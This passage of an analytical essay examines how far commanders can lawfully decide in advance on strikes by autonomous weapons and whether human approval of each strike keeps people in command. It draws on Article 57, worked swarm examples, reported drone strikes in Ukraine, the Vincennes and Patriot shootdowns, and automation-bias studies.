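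| The munition is a tool, before the ICC | The commander meant to attack a civilian or was virtually certain of doing so | The commander | A one-in-ten risk is not virtual certainty |
| The munition is a tool, before a court that accepts recklessness | The commander saw the risk and took it without good reason | The commander | The commander may have had an urgent military reason and no time to check |
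| Corn's proposed liability for officials | The approval process was inadequate and the failure was foreseeable | The official who approved the munition | No such rule exists, and the tests did find the fault |
| State responsibility | The armed forces broke an obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions | The state | Checking on the road crew may not have been feasible |

A prosecutor would probably choose the fourth route because it directly addresses the commander's decision to ignore a known risk to people who might still have been there. Treating the munition as a subordinate would require a court to decide that software can commit a crime, and the prosecutor would still need the same test report to show what the commander should have known.

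If the commander ordered a second launch the next day and told the sergeant about the driver's death, the sergeant would also know of the risk. A court that accepts recklessness might then convict both of them if another driver died. The ICC probably could not convict them unless they were virtually certain that the munition would make the same mistake again.

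## How far ahead a commander can decide

If the munition in the valley is a tool, the people who ordered its use decided on the strike. But the brigade commander gave the order thirty-five minutes before the munition dived, and a road crew can arrive in less time. The law sets no fixed time after which a decision to attack expires. How long the decision remains valid depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change, and on whether the weapon stops before they change.

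### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and places more specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These duties, which Queguiner reviews in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution to the choice of targets and weapons. The ICRC's online casebook also lists a duty, which can arise after launch, to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it.

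Planning always comes before the strike, so the article plainly allows people to decide ahead. Whether it requires people at all is more contested. One can read it as prescribing an analysis without specifying who or what performs it, so software might one day do it. The disarmament organisation Article 36 (2015) rejected this reading at the UN talks, arguing that machines do not make legal judgements and that humans must apply the rules to each attack in its own circumstances. The wording supports the organisation's view, since "those who" plan are people, who can break the law, unlike a munition. But it only establishes that a human must decide, not how long before the strike.

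The duty to cancel is harder to apply, because a commander who has lost the link cannot learn of a reason to cancel. At a round table organised by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL (2021)), one speaker described precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it. The speaker said this obligation falls on those with the authority and practical ability to take precautions. On that reading, the brigade commander breached no duty by failing to recall the munition after the jamming began.

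Article 57 largely prevents commanders from escaping a duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall, because the choice of weapon is itself one of the precautions. Commanders should use a munition with a more robust link if one is available and would achieve the objective. If there is none, they must plan as though nobody can intervene after launch, as Miller recommends.

### How much fits into one attack

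Lawyers often say that commanders must make a legal assessment for each attack, but they disagree about what one attack is. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, and gives no maximum size. Jonathan Kwik, an international lawyer based in the Netherlands, addresses this problem in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024).

The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises Kwik's proposed scale of what might count as one attack. The scale runs from a single shot, through several shots at the same target and bursts at small groups, to a broad campaign against many targets that share a "signature", such as tanks of the same model. A commander would decide how much autonomous activity counts as one attack by considering how close together the strikes are in time and space.

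Whether a swarm's strikes count as one attack or several can change whether a strike is lawful. Suppose a swarm is expected to hit ten tanks, nine on an empty track and one beside a clinic, where five patients would probably die. If the strikes are one attack, the commander weighs the five deaths against all ten tanks, but if they are ten attacks, the commander weighs those deaths against only the tank beside the clinic.

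Some existing law favours the larger unit. Several states, including the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, declared when they joined the Protocol that they would judge military advantage from an attack as a whole. But the Protocol also forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. A commander therefore cannot define an attack so broadly that harm to the clinic is lost in the total.

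Treating every engagement as a separate attack creates a different problem. Either nobody decided on the munition's dive, and Article 57 bound no one, or the commander decided on every dive by ordering the launch, and defining attacks so narrowly achieves little. Kwik's scale avoids both extremes, but it leaves a commander who wants a large attack to judge how large it may be.

A sensible limit is that one attack can reach no further than the assessment behind it. In 2015 Article 36 listed four things that reduce the user's control over a weapon's effects:

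- a longer period of operation
- a wider area
- broader indicators of what counts as a target
- more people and objects nearby that match those indicators

The significance of each of the four factors depends on the others. An hour is short for a weapon that searches for warships in a closed bay, but long for one that searches for lorries near a market.

### Three older weapons

For well over a century, armed forces have used weapons that nobody aims at the moment of firing. These weapons differ greatly in how long after the commander's decision they can strike.

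| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | For how long | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | The place and the trigger, such as contact or a ship's noise or magnetic field | Days to many years, unless a timer disarms it | Usually nobody, short of clearing the mine |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The mode, the ship's position and the criteria for a threat | As long as the crew leaves the mode on | The crew, if they react within seconds |
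| Harpy loitering munition | The search area and the kind of radar signal | Up to many hours | Nobody after launch, if it works as its advertising described |

A mine's position is almost completely fixed, but a long time may pass before a ship sets it off, and that ship may belong to a state that was neutral, or not even at war, when the mine was laid. Governments recognised this problem in the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines, which requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. Anchored mines have no such time limit, but must become harmless if they break loose. States must also take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping.

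A captain who switches the Phalanx gun to automatic also leaves the choice of target to the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) quotes the US Navy's description of a gun that searches, tracks, fires and then checks whether it has destroyed the target. But the captain is aboard, can see on radar that an airliner is approaching and can switch the automatic mode off, so leaving it on is a decision the captain keeps making.

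Harpy is closest to the munition in the valley. Saxon observes that the last human decision is to launch it, which is different from judging a target. How it is used in practice is less certain. The manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a person was always in the loop when the system acquired targets and that current systems had no loitering mode, but its promotional material described Harpy as loitering for many hours and attacking radars autonomously.

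Navies and air forces have mostly used weapons like these in places with few civilians. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and settings. A commander's knowledge will then go out of date faster, even if the weapon recognises its targets better.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a search area holds 40 military and 400 civilian vehicles. A swarm examines each vehicle once and attacks every one it flags as military. It flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the civilian ones. It will therefore attack 38 military and 4 civilian vehicles, so about 10 per cent of its targets will be civilian. The commander weighs this, concludes that the military need justifies the risk, and launches the swarm at five in the morning.

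A curfew ends in a nearby town at six. Another 400 civilian vehicles arrive every hour and stay, so there are 2,000 by ten. The swarm is still searching, and its software works as well as it did at five, but 20 of the 58 targets it has now attacked, or about 34 per cent, were civilian vehicles.

That average understates how bad the later attacks were. If the swarm needed an hour to examine the vehicles that were there at the start, then by six it had attacked every military vehicle it was going to recognise, and all sixteen of its later targets were civilian.

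Suppose also that the area has two halves. Twenty of the military vehicles and 100 of the civilian ones are on a plateau in the north, while the others are in the south, where all the new traffic arrives. Different limits in the same order would have had these results:

| Where and until when the swarm may attack | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
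| Whole area, until 10:00 | 38 | 20 | 34% |
| Whole area, until 06:00 | 38 | 4 | 10% |
| Northern half, until 10:00 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Southern half, until 10:00 | 19 | 19 | 50% |

A one-hour limit would have kept the commander's judgement valid without reducing the military benefit, but the commander had to know about the curfew to choose it. Restricting the swarm to the plateau would have worked whenever the traffic came, but would have spared half the military vehicles. The commander could also have programmed the swarm to stop attacking once it counted more than 500 civilian vehicles, which would have limited the expected number of mistakes to five. That count would have depended on the same sensors, so the commander would have needed to leave a margin for error.

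A cap on the number of strikes does not reliably limit mistakes. If the order had allowed 42 strikes, the swarm would have used them up shortly after six, with only 4 mistakes. If it had set out at ten, when all the traffic was already there, about 14 of its first 42 targets would have been civilian.

Error rates can also change. Devitt describes a ground vehicle whose sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. That figure is trustworthy in conditions that resemble the training data. In fog, the software may mistake every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy can fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. If fog raised the swarm's false alarms from 1 to 5 per cent, the swarm would hit 20 civilian vehicles even if no more traffic arrived. The American directive's limits on time and area would not help, but its reference to other environmental constraints might.

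### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt wants commanders to do this kind of thinking in writing before the operation and to sign the result. She takes the idea from advance care directives, which came into use in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later couldn't speak for themselves. Her version, an advance control directive, would govern a machine while nobody can intervene, which might be because the machine acts too fast, because too many machines act at once, or because a submarine drone does so little for weeks that nobody can stay attentive.

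Commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists would first work through scenarios together. In simulation, they would slow down a fast weapon until people could follow each of its choices, and speed up a slow one. The directive would then include the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may perform, the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for what. The machine would keep a record of its actions and deliver it when contact resumed. Higher commanders would have to understand the directive in summary and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

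Saxon proposes almost the opposite. He thinks faster swarms will reduce people to "programmers of the law", and wants designers to slow the weapons to a speed at which humans can still reason during the operation. Those people could then see what is actually happening as they reason, but an enemy missile will not slow down to match, which is the advantage of Devitt's approach.

The medical comparison is most useful for judging what makes a directive valid. A patient's signature means little if doctors gave the patient misleading information. Devitt applies the same rule to a commander who is given partial information to suit somebody's agenda. A brigade commander who signs a directive without being told that the munition mistakes excavators for tanks has not decided to run that risk. She also notes that courts and doctors give more weight to a wish the patient has discussed repeatedly with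 experts than to one mentioned in a single conversation, which is a good standard for military planning too.

The comparison fails in other respects, because a patient decides about his or her own body, while a commander decides about other people, who have agreed to nothing. Devitt discusses a related objection, that commanders face no physical danger, and answers that they still risk blame and lasting moral distress. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they do not give them a patient's right to choose.

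A care directive also has people to interpret it. If a patient has refused a ventilator and then catches a treatable infection, a doctor and a relative can discuss whether the refusal was meant for that situation. The munition has only its instructions, with nobody to interpret them. In Devitt's scheme, experts assess imagined situations beforehand, and the machine assesses the real one by comparing sensor data with those scenarios. The French ethics committee reserves assessment of the real situation for the command. The machine's comparison would be least useful in a situation that nobody had imagined.

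Care directives have a poor record even with doctors at the bedside. Devitt cites evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and unpredictably. She sees this as a serious warning for anyone planning to use autonomous systems in confused fighting. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can have a narrow set of functions and will not change their minds. This makes a directive easier to enforce but no more likely to be right. She also recalls the British attack at Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster. A directive for a machine would have to be even more detailed than that plan.

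Devitt claims that if a particular use of a weapon is justified, there should be a document recording why. She does not claim that signing a directive makes a weapon acceptable. A commander can probably foresee enough to write a good document for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, which is one of her less controversial examples. For a month's search of a province, the document would either be enormous or leave out most of what could happen.

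### Kwik on control through the targeting cycle

Kwik's doctoral thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), relies on targeting procedures that armed forces already have. He takes the position of a field commander and asks how to keep control of the weapon throughout the targeting cycle. The practical result is a set of flowcharts. On this approach, the commander exercises control through a series of decisions about using the weapon, and much of that control consists of being ready to reject or restrict its use.

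To make a reasoned decision to deploy, a commander needs information about the weapon's technical parameters, the place where it will operate and the enemy's countermeasures. The commander then has to consider whether the law rules the weapon out, whether because the attack would be indiscriminate or disproportionate or because of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. If the weapon is still lawful, the commander considers which extra precautions its technology requires and whether another weapon would serve the military purpose better.

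In the valley, the brigade commander would start with the test report on excavators and the road crew's schedule, then consider how to cancel the attack despite the expected jamming. Roorda's account of NATO targeting includes many of the same factors as Kwik's, but Kwik adds countermeasures. These matter a great deal for decisions made in advance because an enemy tries to make the commander's assessment wrong, whereas traffic does so only by accident.

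In Zaporizhzhia, for example, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. An error rate measured on uncovered tanks in the spring would be of little use to a Russian commander in predicting errors on covered tanks in August.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

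In June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist*, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, that Ukrainian forces had tested ten fully autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. This may have been the first deliberate use of fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said that the drones had no link and sent no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

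The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. If this is accurate, the side that launched them had fixed their number, their mode and the area, and the drones selected the truck and the soldiers. It is much less clear how long they were to search and what the software would have ignored. "Everything it sees" may be a salesman's exaggeration, and the system may have looked only for people and vehicles.

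The account depends entirely on Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones and has a commercial interest in making them look impressive. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially bars AI from the final stage of an interception. There is no video from the drones, so the deaths are inferred from later observations by other drones. That inference is reasonable but far from proven, because the battlefield was full of artillery and piloted drones that could also have caused the deaths.

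Whether the commander decided on these deaths depends mostly on what the unit knew about the area before launch. If recent reconnaissance showed only Russian positions, "anything in this area" meant nearly the same thing as "Russian soldiers". But it also covered any soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and no precaution before launch could have identified them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

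On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports the conclusions of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Close to the station, it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

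The evidence for autonomy is stronger than in the Bakhmut case, but it comes almost entirely from one party to the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. According to Ukrainian officials, the one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and code.

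Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A drone that flies to programmed coordinates would also be silent and need no antenna. Nvidia confirmed that photographs by *New York Times* reporters showed its minicomputers, but several kinds of Russian weapon contain such modules, and a computer can be used for navigation alone. The code that lists types of target is the best evidence that the drone selected one, but the account of what it contains comes from Ukrainian officials. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, but, as Meduza notes, the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article.

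The deaths may also have had little to do with the choice of target. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, before it reached any tank. A badly programmed cruise missile could have done the same.

By Kramer's account, the operators chose one particular station, and the drone chose only what to hit there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) understates this decision in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asking who intended these deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone might even count as semi-autonomous if the station was the target and the tank only the point of aim.

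Local air defence officials say that Russia has tested these drones on civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. Unless the station was serving a military purpose for Russia's enemy, the attack was unlawful when the operators launched it, and the drone's later selection of a target could not make it lawful. Questions about criminal intent remain, but Gaeta argues that the user of such a weapon carries out the act of attack even when the weapon engages an unintended target.

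Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues more convincingly that once a drone loses its link, people can be judged only on what they did before launch. Investigators may never learn what the drone's sensors detected, so a commander's written assessment could be the main evidence of whether the decision to launch was careful.

The main positions would judge the two commanders roughly as follows, if the accounts are true:

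| Position | The commander near Bakhmut | The commander of the Zaporizhzhia strike |
|---|---|---|
| A commander may decide in advance. | Decided on the deaths if reconnaissance was recent and the area and time were narrow. | Decided to attack the station, and has to justify that target and the risk on the way to it. |
| Command must keep the assessment of the situation. | Kept command if officers assessed the area and set firm limits. The later inspection could support a proper report. | Kept command, but used it for an attack that appears unlawful. |
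| A human must decide on each attack. | Did not decide who would be hit. Those who accept one order for several engagements might count the test as one attack, but the ICRC would ban weapons that target people in any case. | Decided on the attack but not on the exact target, and could not stop it. |
| A weapon is not a subordinate. | Used ten weapons, and cannot say that they made the decision. | Used a weapon, and cannot blame it for the choice of target. |

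The commander in Zaporizhzhia probably decided more about the strike than the commander near Bakhmut did, but has the weaker legal case. Deciding close to the strike does not make the decision lawful. The Bakhmut test raises the harder question about command because the target could be anyone who happened to be there.

### Weapons that keep learning

In all of these examples, the weapon stays the same between launch and strike, but a weapon that learns during use may change after the commander launches it. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data before deployment, from continual learning systems, which keep updating themselves afterwards. It does not count the Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia drones as continual learning systems.

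Suppose the swarm in the worked example finds several tanks under camouflage nets and learns to treat a covered shape as a sign of a tank. When it then encounters farm lorries under tarpaulins, its false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. It hits 20 of the original 400 civilian vehicles, although no new traffic has arrived and nobody has crossed the boundary. Limits on time and area still reduce the number of lorries it can encounter, but they no longer keep the commander's judgement valid, because that judgement was based on the 1 per cent rate.

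Certification has the same weakness, since it shows only that a weapon met certain requirements under particular conditions at one time. An enemy can also deliberately mistrain the weapon by showing it decoys. Devitt's directives rest on the assumption that the machine cannot depart from what people authorised, but a weapon may keep to its list of permitted targets and still change what it classifies as a tank.

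The usual remedies are to monitor the weapon and to switch it off when its behaviour changes. Homeland Security Newswire recommends both, but both need a working link to the weapon, and the commander has to decide furthest ahead when there isn't one. The ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ban would probably cover many weapons that learn to recognise targets during a mission.

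A narrower rule would remove most of the difficulty by letting the weapon adjust to wind or a damaged propeller while freezing the part that recognises targets. Any learning about targets could wait until people had checked the data, as the French ethics committee prefers. The weapon would sometimes fail to recognise a tank under an unfamiliar camouflage net, but the commander would at least be sending a weapon whose target recognition matched the test report.

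## Whether approving each strike keeps a commander in command

Someone can approve a strike without deciding much, although many people imagine approval of each strike when they hear that a human must decide on each attack. A decision made in advance can go wrong because traffic arrives, fog comes down or the software changes, and having a person approve each strike at the time would seem to avoid these problems.

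Suppose the radio link in the valley holds. The munition finds a vehicle, and the operator's screen shows a blurred shape in a box marked "tank". The operator has ten seconds left to approve or refuse the strike, and approves it. If the picture was good enough to show a turret, and the operator could realistically have refused, the operator probably decided on the strike. If the operator could make out only the box and the label, they could judge only whether to trust the software, and the commander had largely settled that question by sending the munition.

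### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and can track many aircraft at once. The crew fired the missiles by hand. An officer pressed the wrong button several times before selecting the weapon correctly, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key.

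Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which produced the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Aegis system had recorded data, so his team could compare the instrument readings with the crew's reports.

| Time (GMT) | What the instruments recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
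| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, at about 6,200 feet | An operator reports a transponder code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and others repeat it. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles. An officer calls out that this may be a commercial aircraft. |
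| 06:52 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire. |
| 06:53:45 | 15 miles away, above 11,000 feet | Over the next 20 seconds, a petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet and still climbing | Rogers turns the key. |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the aircraft. |

The F-14 label came from a brief reading that never recurred. The operator's equipment was probably still pointed at the airfield, which military aircraft also used, and may have picked up one on the ground.

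The mistake about altitude is harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console showed the aircraft climbing. Medical experts suggested that stress had led him to reject information that did not fit the attack he expected. Rogers's air defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own screen. The large displays Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time.

Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that he had less than a minute to decide. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. His authority to fire was clear. Standing orders allowed only him and one other officer to release weapons, and his superior, who had no time to verify the identification, had agreed to the attack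 if Rogers warned the aircraft first. Rogers warned it and got no answer.

Rogers therefore did decide on this strike. He could have refused, and at 20 miles he chose to wait because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. But his approval did not make the decision well informed, because several of his beliefs when he fired were false.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put most of the blame on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. He found that the crew had made mistakes but had not acted culpably, and that Aegis had worked as designed. He doubted that the false altitude reports had changed the outcome, while Crist thought the last of them might have been pivotal. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned no disciplinary action. Rogers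 therefore kept a clean record, though he had turned the firing key himself. The captain of the *Fitzgerald*, by contrast, lost his command over a collision that happened while he was asleep. However, the military was judging its own officers, and its report records that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters during the gunfight.

According to the official report, Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed it could identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. This contradicts those who cite the case as one in which humans overruled a machine that was right, as people sometimes do. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

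### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate instruments. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the software in American Patriot batteries misidentified what it had detected.

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The psychologist John Hawley explains in a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that an operator has to order each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system launches unless somebody stops it.

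In March and April 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that training had taught the operators to trust the software.

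That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had weak communications with other units, so crews often could not check with them what was in the sky. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory review put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with engagements of two friendly aircraft and nine missiles.

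The crews' training made it harder for them to catch a mistake. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

The board's full report is classified, and the published summary omits how long each crew had, what was on their screens and who authorised each launch. It is therefore unclear whether a person approved these shots or only failed to stop them. Either way, a crew that saw the label "ballistic missile" and could not check it had little to decide. People well above the crews had made the more important decision, which was to run the batteries this way with many friendly aircraft overhead.

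The board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended setting up safe corridors for friendly aircraft returning to base and fixing the system for recognising them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

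*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

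How often people changed their answers after advice from the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

That may be right, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

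In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. They used only the easier pictures for this, in which participants could check the advice by eye.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
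| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging approval, since it estimates how often a bad recommendation would be approved. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the cadets were roughly half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, but they still did so about one time in twelve. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

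Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret. The number of rounds they count is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The difference between the groups may come from military training, but the experiment can't show that. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also volunteered in exchange for a tiny amount of course credit.

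Approving real strikes also seems harder than the participants' task. They had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the software's label first and may never form a separate opinion. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, an approver will be least alert when using the best software, whose rare mistakes are the hardest to spot.

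Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier work with military samples had mostly measured attitudes to AI. The rate for serving officers is still unknown, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test on non-commissioned officers and on mid- and late-career officers, who are much closer to the people who approve strikes.

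### Software that proposes targets

In the experiments, people judged one object at a time. Newer decision-support software searches large amounts of data and produces lists of targets for people to approve.

The best-known examples are two Israeli systems: Gospel, which mostly proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues write that Israeli forces used them in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and to search databases of suspected combatants. It is much less clear how carefully anyone checked the results. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike that Lavender had proposed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think this was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing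 to accept under their rules of engagement.

That correction may defend the operators, but it makes individual approval look less important. Suppose a commander allows strikes on anyone the software rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, and the ratings are accurate. Up to one in ten people on the list may not be fighters. An analyst who reads a file for twenty minutes can remove some of them, but only with information that the software lacked or misread. If the file contains only the data behind the rating, the analyst will mostly confirm it. In that case, the commander who chose 90 per cent instead of 98 decided more about who would die than the analyst did.

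The dispute over whether approval takes seconds or minutes matters less for Gospel. With time and good intelligence, it may be fairly easy to establish whether a building is a military target. But the number of civilians inside can change within an hour, so even a careful approval may be out of date by the time of the strike.

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues describe how about twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the number of targets stays the same, each of those twenty must handle a hundred times as many. Much of the work they no longer do is probably searching and copying, which can be dropped without harm, but some of it may have given a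 colleague the chance to notice that something was wrong.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), which relied on statements by US military units. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

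If 1,000 targets are struck in a day, the average interval between them is about 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long any one person deliberated over a target.

The same 1,000 strikes can follow from long or short reviews, because many people can work at once. Reviewing each target for 30 minutes on the day would take 500 hours, which 42 officers could cover in twelve-hour shifts. A single commander approving all 1,000 in one such shift would average 43 seconds per target.

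The reviews may also have taken place before that day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets (The Washington Times (2026)). One officer reviewing 1,000 files over 30 eight-hour days would have had more than 14 minutes for each. Officers would have had less time to review targets discovered during the fighting, and the number of those targets is not public.

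The pace later fell. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. The slower pace doesn't show that anyone thought for longer about each target, because by then forces had probably used up much of their prewar target list and may have had less time for each new one.

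Senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds" (DefenseScoop). Both statements can be true, but they leave open how much the person making the final decision knows. If software finds in seconds what took an analyst a day, the officer who approves the strike could have more time to think, or the force could use the time saved to strike more targets.

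On the first day, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The Arms Control Association cites a *New York Times* report in which US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The finding does not show whether software proposed the target, how old the information was or what the approving officer saw. Those facts would be far more informative about human approval than the average interval is.

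### Is poor approval a reason to drop it?

Defenders of human approval can reasonably reply that if an officer approves a strike badly for lack of time, information or training, the remedy is to provide more of these, and that the failure does not show the weapon should decide by itself.

Both official inquiries took roughly this view, and neither responded to a human failure by proposing to remove the humans. After the *Vincennes*, Crowe wanted the main display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a senior officer to confirm important reports. Crist suggested a programme to test how stress affects the crews of complex warships, partly through battle simulations. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control.

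The captain of another American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, which gives this reply some support. His ship was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, and he considered the aircraft's course, the absence of radar signals, past experience and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He had an easier task, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in the gunfight, but the defenders' point is that human judgement worked in these better conditions.

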